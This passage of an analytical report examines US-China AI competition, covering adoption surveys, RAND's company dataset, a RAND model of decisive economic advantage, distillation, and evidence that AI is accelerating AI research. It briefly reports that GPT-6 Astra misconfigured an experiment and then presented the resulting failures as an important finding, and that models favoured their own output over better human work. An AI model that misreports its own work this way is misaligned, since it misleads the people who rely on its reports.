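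But Southeast Asia and Latin America are also where Winter-Levy and Tawil expect the strongest competition from China. The export programme is meant to persuade governments there that the United States is a dependable supplier, and a new licence requirement makes that harder. American policy can also change quickly. According to Lawfare, the government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models, then restored it 18 days later. Countries that Washington trusts may get much better terms. In late November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

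For now, a Malaysian company that cannot get a licence has few good alternatives, because Huawei has so few chips to spare. If Huawei can supply more in 2027 or 2028, the same restrictions will give such companies a stronger reason to switch.

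## How far has AI spread through the economy?

One reason people call AI early is that workers still do most tasks without it. Companies and governments are buying chips and data centres mainly for use they expect in the future. Recent estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from about 6 to 78 percent because researchers have asked about different things.

### Four measures of adoption

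The broadest measure is how many people use AI at all. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Eurostat put the figure for the EU at 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in 2025. China's official internet information centre counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population. All three figures have probably risen since. They are weak evidence of commitment, however, because trying a chatbot usually costs nothing. Free versions are so common that most users never encounter the price differences between American and Chinese models, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026).

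A second measure is the share of firms that use AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives at 69 percent of the firms reported some current use of AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. The most common use was generating text, at 41 percent of firms.

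At the end of 2025, only about 18 percent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The other survey's American figure is more than four times as high, although the two surveys took place at nearly the same time. The Census Bureau's short reference period excludes occasional users, and its sample includes many very small businesses. NBER reports that larger firms are significantly more likely to use AI.

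A third measure is the share of working time that people spend using AI. Bick and colleagues estimated it at 5.7 percent of American working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. Averaged over all workers, that is a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. This measure works well for chatbots but badly for agents. If an employee spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent, which then works for six hours, only the five minutes count. The share of work that AI does could therefore grow quickly while the share of hours people spend using it barely changes.

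Productivity is the hardest to measure because national statistics give output per hour for the whole economy and cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), the full paper on the four-country survey, reports that over 80 percent of firms saw no effect from AI on their productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Bick and colleagues asked workers how much time AI saved them, and the answers came to about 1.6 percent of all working hours, but saved time raises output only if people do something useful with it.

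| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do you use generative AI? | 54.6% of Americans aged 18–64 (August 2025) |
| Firms, broad question | Does your firm use any AI at present? | 69% in four countries, 78% in the United States (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| Firms, narrow question | Did your business use AI in the past two weeks? | About 18% in the United States (end of 2025) |
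| Working time | How long did you use generative AI at work last week? | 5.7% of American working hours (August 2025) |
| Productivity | Has AI changed your firm's productivity in the past three years? | Over 80% of firms in four countries saw no effect |

These surveys were done before companies had the most capable agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of the gaps between the measures than of current levels of adoption. A firm may need years to change how it works, even though a person can start using AI in a minute.

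### Is China ahead in adoption?

CSIS considers it unclear whether China uses AI more widely than the United States, because the surveys contradict each other. Advocates of diffusion often say that it does. In a July 2024 survey by SAS, a software company, and Coleman Parkes Research, the leader depended on how adoption was measured. China led in the share of organisations using generative AI, by 83 percent to 65 percent, but the United States led in the share that had fully implemented it, by 24 percent to 19 percent.

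Returns are also uneven in China. Yicai's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports on a survey of 205 executives, almost half of whom were getting less from AI than they had hoped. Many could not clearly calculate their return. PwC surveyed 1,217 companies worldwide for *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026) and found that heavy use of AI had not yet produced measurable returns for many of them. Chinese firms may be ahead in some uses, but they also seem to face a delay between adopting AI and seeing returns.

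The Chinese government wants to spread AI across many sectors, as Chan told Congress, and has set adoption targets, mainly through a programme called AI Plus. The State Council's August 2025 plan calls for AI agents and "intelligent terminals", such as phones and cars with built-in AI, to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan does not clearly define this rate, so officials could meet much of the target by counting new phones.

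A January 2026 plan for manufacturing is more specific. By 2027, Beijing wants three to five general-purpose models in serious use in factories, 1,000 industrial agents, and 500 example applications for other companies to follow. The plan also calls for two or three companies with global influence to lead the ecosystem, so Beijing is pursuing diffusion and an ecosystem advantage together.

### What 1,181 companies build

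The think tank RAND published the most detailed comparison of American and Chinese AI companies, *AI Development in the United States and China*, on 17 August 2026. The researchers built a dataset from public information on 743 American and 438 Chinese firms that develop AI. They did not question any companies, although the headline of Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, calls the study a survey. Zhou reprints the study's introduction, and Liu (2026), in *美智库*, describes the rest in detail, in Chinese.

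The researchers began with 26,629 candidates from career records, research papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept only businesses that develop their own AI, excluding those that just install other companies' products or supply chips and data. AI agents, mostly running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched for facts about each firm. To check the agents, people researched 25 randomly chosen firms without seeing the agents' answers, and the researchers kept only variables on which the two agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Because the sample was small, even if the agents matched the human answers for 23 of the 25 firms, their true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75 percent.

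Liu also notes that the data date from January and February 2026, leave out universities and government institutes, and are less complete for China, so the Chinese counts are minimums. The definition is also strict. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) cites a Chinese government institute that counted 13,725 AI companies in the United States and 6,003 in China.

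About 19 percent of the AI developers in both the United States and China make foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. But 61 percent of the American firms sell only software, compared with 26 percent of the Chinese firms, many more of which work on robots and self-driving vehicles. Chinese firms are also more likely to belong to a diversified group (56.6 percent compared with 28.8 percent) and to build AI mainly for their own company or group (16 percent compared with 10 percent).

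| Field | American firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% (about 110) | 30% (about 130) |
| Transport | 15% (about 110) | 26% (about 115) |
| Energy | 6% (about 45) | 12% (about 55) |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% (about 210) | 17% (about 75) |
| Scientific research | 10% (about 75) | 5% (about 20) |
| Cybersecurity | 7% (about 50) | 3% (about 15) |

China's lead in industrial AI is much smaller when measured by the approximate number of firms, calculated from the percentages, than by the percentages themselves. China has slightly more developers in manufacturing, while the United States has nearly three times as many in healthcare. Neither figure measures total effort, because firms vary enormously in size.

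Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) attributes the pattern to what is scarce in each economy. American companies want to save the time of expensive professionals, and Chinese companies want more efficient production lines. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the dataset. The dataset also cannot show that Chinese factories use more AI, because it covers the firms that develop AI, not the factories that might buy it.

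### High scores, unfinished work

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use, and faster than any large organisation changes its procedures. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

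The research group Epoch AI has tried to find out why high scores don't lead to more change. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, so a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

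The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who trusted that report would have drawn a false conclusion, and finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

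*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six recent models in November. None met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so an employer cannot safely rely on them to check their own work.

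Epoch is a small research organisation, and its tasks may be harder to automate than most office work, but its results help explain the gap between use and productivity. As long as somebody has to check and repair AI's work, it may save only part of the time a task takes. It saves much more once the work is reliable enough to use unchecked. Epoch has already dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If AI is close to the required standard on many tasks, a modest improvement in the models could cause a sudden increase in use.

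For some tasks, the obstacle to using AI is its price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become even more uneven. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design, law and finance, where they think the best models are worth most, and leaves out government and real estate. Some industries may never make much use of the most expensive models, even as cheaper ones spread.

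Approval takes time too. Graylin cites reports that the American military used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan recent operations against Iran, because approving a model for classified work can take over a year. On OpenRouter, by contrast, a leading model version loses most of its share within months.

### What the investment boom shows

Investors are spending as though AI will soon be in general use. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly equal to 2 percent of American economic output. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Heavy spending on infrastructure before most people use it is typical of what Perez calls the installation period.

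Physical limits are slowing data centre construction. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 1,000 in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA names delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as the main constraints. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and some will never be built.

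Low use is therefore partly due to scarce supply, which keeps prices high and has forced some developers to turn customers away. Scarcity also makes an early position more valuable, because a company that already has a grid connection and a chip contract can expand while its rivals wait, even if their models are better.

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the main index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After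 another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly below its level a month earlier. The decline is sharp but so far much smaller than the dot-com crash of 2000–2002, when the index lost 78 percent.

A fall in the use of AI would be much stronger evidence against it than a fall in share prices. Even a full crash would not prove that AI is useless or that its growth is over. Railway shares collapsed in Britain in the 1840s and internet shares in 2000, long before either technology reached its widest use. A crash could mean that investors had expected profits too soon or from the wrong companies. Reuters' list of worries suggests it could also mean that loans and political support ran out before demand did.

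A crash would not show whether AI is at an early stage either, because mature industries also have crashes and shares can fall when interest rates rise. But one would fit Perez's sequence, in which a crash separates installation from deployment.

A crash could still change which companies win. Start-ups that depend on investors would probably fail first, while Alphabet and Microsoft could continue to pay for AI with income from their other businesses. The market would then become more concentrated. Alternatively, bankrupt companies might sell their data centres cheaply to newcomers. But AI chips age quickly, unlike the fibre-optic cable left by the dot-com boom, and companies usually write them off within about six years. The buildings and grid connections would keep their value longer.

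### Does low use mean that AI is early?

People spend so little of their working time using AI that most of the decisions that could lock them in to a supplier are still ahead. Even if the share of American working hours spent using AI had tripled since August 2025, people would still do over four fifths of their work without it. Most companies have not yet reorganised their work around one supplier's agents, and a newcomer can grow by winning first-time buyers. Switching costs protect leaders least in these conditions. If companies have to redesign their work to gain much from AI, as factories did with electric motors, they may also change suppliers when they do so.

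This argument assumes that later users will choose freely, but their choice may be limited to a few suppliers that became dominant while use was still low. In the disk drive industry, for example, the best time to enter had passed before most of the growth in sales. A company that first adopts AI in 2029 might do so through the office software and cloud services it already uses, which would strengthen today's leading companies.

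Ownership is already concentrated. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the United States, calculates that the ten largest listed American companies all had a major stake in large-scale AI in September 2026 and together made up over 35 percent of the value of all listed shares. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and many of these companies were already very large before the AI boom. The concentration of chips, cloud services and grid connections is better evidence, because a newcomer cannot quickly acquire its own at any price.

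The case for early control is therefore strongest in the lower layers of the stack. It is weaker for models, where new suppliers have won large shares within months, and weakest for agents and industrial applications, where much of the work of adapting AI to particular jobs is still to be done. Low use is a reason to expect openings in those upper layers, but not to expect another company to become as dominant as Nvidia.

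Official surveys could test this by recording which suppliers new users choose at each layer, and whether late adopters choose the same ones as early adopters. The Census Bureau asks only whether a business used AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Its chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. A downloaded model should be much easier to replace than equipment on a mobile mast, if the company knows which of its products contain the model.

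## Could a lead in capability settle the race first?

A company can replace its AI supplier only while another supplier offers something comparable. People who think capability will decide the race doubt that comparable alternatives will last. They expect the best models to help build still better ones, which could put the leader so far ahead that its rivals' users and developers no longer matter. Leads in technology usually shrink as rivals imitate, hire and invest, so people who hold this view need to explain why a lead in AI would grow instead.

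### RAND's model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Sytsma looks for such reasons with a mathematical model. Sytsma calls an economic advantage decisive if it feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI can replace human workers in any job. It tracks three gaps between them: technology (Δx), or how good the AI is; deployment (Δz), or how much work the economy gives it; and hardware (Δh), or the capacity to run it. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

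The yearly change in each gap is:

- technology: φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)
- deployment: ξ + λzΔz + ρΔx − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- hardware: ψ + λhΔh + μΔy

Here Δy is the gap in income per person, which grows with the gaps in technology and deployment.

| Term | What it does | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a head start, then fade | 0 to 1 |
| λxΔx | Shrinks the technology gap through imitation if λx is negative, or widens it if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
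| λzΔz | Shrinks the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λhΔh | Shrinks the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β min(Δz, Δh) | Improves the leader's technology through experience of using it, as far as hardware allows | 0 to 1 |
| ρΔx | Spreads the leader's AI more widely because it is better | 0 to 1 |
| τ max(Δz − Δh, 0) | Slows deployment once the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
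| μΔy | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

An ecosystem advantage would appear in this model mainly as a lead in deployment. With the simulated values of λz, such a lead halves every two to eight years unless something renews it. Lock-in would bring λz closer to zero, but the model has no separate term for it. The model also leaves out increasing returns among adopters, except through β, which represents the cycle in which use improves the product.

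### When a gap widens

Once the head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment form a feedback loop. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this second technology gap is below 1, the lead shrinks with each pass through the loop. The gaps therefore shrink only if the product of the two decay rates, λxλz, exceeds the product of the two feedbacks, βρ. The sum λx + λz must also be negative.

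Sytsma gives values for four illustrative cases:

| Case | Decay rates multiplied | Feedbacks multiplied | With plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Gaps widen |
| Development flywheel | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Gaps widen |
| Intelligence explosion | No decay in technology, because λx is +0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Gaps widen |

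In the flywheel case, AI does not speed up AI research, and rivals imitate quickly. The gaps still widen because use improves the technology and better technology attracts more use. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and use would be about 21 percent ahead after one year and 47 percent ahead after two.

The stable-gap case fails the test too, but the hardware limit keeps its gap stable. When the leader lacks the hardware to run more AI, a different loop takes over, in which higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more use, which improves the technology. If investment also responds quickly, the gap shrinks only if |λx| × (|λh| − μ) exceeds βμ. The stable-gap values narrowly meet this condition (0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, against 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01), but the gap would take about 30 years to halve. The flywheel values still fail it (0.02 against 0.09), though the logarithm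 of the gap now doubles every four to five years instead of every year. Scarce hardware can therefore hold steady a lead that would otherwise grow, and relieving the shortage could let it grow.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the first table. The 4,000 runs each simulate 20 years and cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with investment responding either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how many ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from parity, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

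A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. In another 28 percent, the gap was widening but had not reached that level, and the leader's income averaged only 30 percent higher after 20 years. In the remaining 21 percent, the two economies were converging. A longer head start hardly changed the share that converged, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. These gaps occurred in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment.

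Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the hundredfold cases, or 96 percent. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others. The flywheel drove only two, because a leader whose use of AI grows quickly soon reaches the hardware limit.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma writes that β and ρ, the two feedbacks in the flywheel, are "entirely without empirical precedent", and drew both evenly between 0 and 1 to cover as many possibilities as possible. The range for λx, −0.30 to 0.50, matters even more. About 62 percent of the draws are positive, so technology is self-reinforcing from the start in most runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Giving self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance, and keeping every other range, would lower the overall share from 51 percent to about 13 percent.

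The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several assumptions. Better software currently doubles what AI developers can do with a given amount of computing power about every six months, a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of the progress would affect the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals imitated it. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 gives about 0.5.

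But this calculation gives the speed at which the leader would pull away, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. A constant speed advantage widens a lead by the same amount each year. A positive λx widens it exponentially, which requires the speed advantage to grow with the lead. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that λx is positive.

The model also leaves out alliances, trade in AI services and accidents involving AI that escapes control. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would stop growing once it became very large.

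### Acting early or late

Sytsma then tested how the follower could respond in the hundredfold cases. In the main test, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

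| Policy at medium strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 15% |

Even strong denial at this point prevented only 12 percent of the self-reinforcing cases. Starting it earlier raised the figure to about 25 percent. Of the other cases, strong denial prevented 93 percent and weak denial prevented 30 percent.

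Sytsma concludes that a follower's timing matters more than how forcefully it acts. This fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the others, in which strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points. The figures for those other cases come from only about 80 runs.

The experiment does not test denial and ecosystem containment on equal terms, so containment's poor result does not settle the argument between capability and ecosystems. Denial changes five parameters and containment only three, and denial weakens the feedback from use to technology twice as much. The experiment also covers only a follower's actions, whereas in the contest between the United States and China, the leader is restricting chips.

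### How quickly rivals catch up

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that the American lead in models was six to nine months. Sacks gave the same range in June, while Graylin estimated two to three months. These are informed judgments rather than measurements, but they don't suggest that the lead grew much during the year. Wang also estimated that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. If the lead remains only several months despite that advantage, imitation must be fairly effective.

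One form of imitation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gains some of the ability that the stronger model's developer paid to create, without seeing that model's parameters or training data. Three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

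How much distillation has helped narrow the gap is uncertain. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Copying alone does not easily explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at website programming, since a model that only imitates another should rarely outperform it. Open-weight models also let other followers start near the frontier.

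Catching up could become harder. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but now emphasises that the gap in computing capacity is widening and expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American ones. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The rate of imitation in RAND's model therefore depends partly on American policy.

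In that model, hardware limits the leader only if its advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. No survey suggests that Americans use anything like seven times as much AI as the Chinese, so with the sevenfold figure, hardware would not restrain the American lead, and the outcome would depend on β and ρ, the least known values. But American laboratories are short of chips too, and the model misses shortages that affect both economies because it only compares the two.

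Some evidence on β comes from narrow products. The search-engine study found that all of Google's data would barely improve Bing, while Tencent's code-completion model improved considerably when it learned from developers' corrections. Neither result justifies setting β at 0.9 for a whole economy, as the flywheel case does. The evidence for a strong ρ is better, at least among developers, who move to more capable models within weeks when switching is easy.

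The gap in capability can also grow faster than the lead measured in months. Suppose a country is six months ahead and doubles its pace, while its follower keeps the old pace. After a year, the follower is nine months behind, because it has reached the level the leader passed nine months earlier. But the leader moved at twice the old pace during those nine months, so the gap in capability has tripled. A lead of six to nine months in November could represent the same gap as in June only if the pace of progress did not change.

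### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed outside study of the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

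Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on an index combining many benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

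METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two.

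By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google attributed Argon's unusually high capability score to more computing power and investment.

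A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

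The two statements could both be true. AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole process faster if people still have to check results or wait for experiments. Google's practices may also have changed between the October report and the interview. But the October finding is better evidence for the period it covers, because the report examined speed directly, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement and had an interest in presenting the company as a leader.

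Choosing which experiments to run could be the bottleneck, since computing power is scarce and most ideas fail. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill in *TasteVal* (October 2026) with eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments, had a fixed coding agent run them, and drew conclusions. The researchers compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

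That is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only carry out experiments that people design. But the result may not apply to longer projects with vaguer goals, since the models in Epoch AI's tests did worse on tasks that needed judgment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also includes data on its researchers' use of coding agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that agents complete inside the companies, at 80 percent success, with lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as equivalent to real research, which is messier. Research could still be accelerating, because agents that complete only short tasks can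 save a lot of time.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers expect automation to accelerate progress rapidly, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Doubling one company's pace is more than most software tools have achieved, but far less than the fourfold acceleration behind RAND's upper limit. Putting METR's figure into Sytsma's formula gives about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

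Even that would overstate the effect on the gap if followers get the same help. A Chinese laboratory can use coding agents too, including Chinese ones, and may benefit nearly as much. To show that AI research makes a lead self-reinforcing, one would need evidence that the leader's models speed up research more than those available to followers, and that the difference grows as the lead does. No published study measures this. Such an effect may also become harder to detect, since METR finds that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

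### Leads that rivals cannot see

Estimates of the gap usually compare released models, but laboratories use new models internally before releasing them. METR's data from Anthropic included unreleased models, though METR's researchers did not have unrestricted access. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far these delays skew the estimates. If the leader holds back its models for six months and the follower releases its own at once, an apparent lead of three months is really nine, whereas the public comparison is about right if both wait equally long.

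Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use, so holding models back also slows imitation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related effect with a mathematical model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and both risk a disaster if the better system gets too far ahead of safety research. When the danger is high enough, each firm can have reason to slow down if the other does too. But if new capabilities stay hidden for a time, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes racing more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

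A company that holds models back also loses sales and whatever it could have learned from users. This weakens its ecosystem and, in RAND's model, the feedback from deployment to technology. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pause could widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public sees, and the wait slightly slows the use of AI to improve AI.

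Public rankings of American companies have changed too often to suggest that any of them has a decisive lead. In August 2025 Sacks argued that five companies were competing vigorously at the frontier and that fears of a single dominant model had been wrong, though he added that this "could change" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). A year later, SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* put Google DeepMind's chances of having the best model again at zero. By November Kavukcuoglu was explaining the laboratory's improved standing, so the forecast was premature at best, even though it came from specialists who follow the industry closely.

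### What the forecasts imply for ecosystems

If progress becomes self-reinforcing, the value of an ecosystem lead depends on how soon that happens. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but notes that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. On that timetable, an ecosystem would have little time to build lock-in and would mainly be useful for bringing in money for chips before the decisive period.

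Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Sacks's five-year test of market share ends at about the same time.

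If Patel is right, AI could do most of the technical work of changing suppliers by then, so customers would stay with a supplier mostly because of personal data, contracts and trust. An ecosystem could still decide which company wins if several reach expert-level AI within a few months of each other, because customers would then have several good products to choose from. It would help much less against a rival with far better models.

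The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. AI could match the best researchers years before it automates all work, so Patel and Erdil are partly predicting different things, and their disagreement is smaller than the gap between their dates.

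On Erdil's timetable, an ecosystem won by 2030 could earn money for about ten years before full automation. That is long enough to repay a large investment. But Internet Explorer lost its lead in about the same time, so the ecosystem would still have to survive new kinds of product. Erdil also puts the chance of an early explosion at one in five, which is high for an investor who plans to recover the cost in the 2030s.

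An ecosystem would matter most if progress slowed, as in Sytsma's scaling-wall case. Competitors' models would catch up with the leader's, so customers would have less reason to switch for better performance. They would choose based on price, reliability and how well a product fits with the tools they already use. A company with many committed users and developers could therefore keep an advantage after the lead in capability had disappeared.
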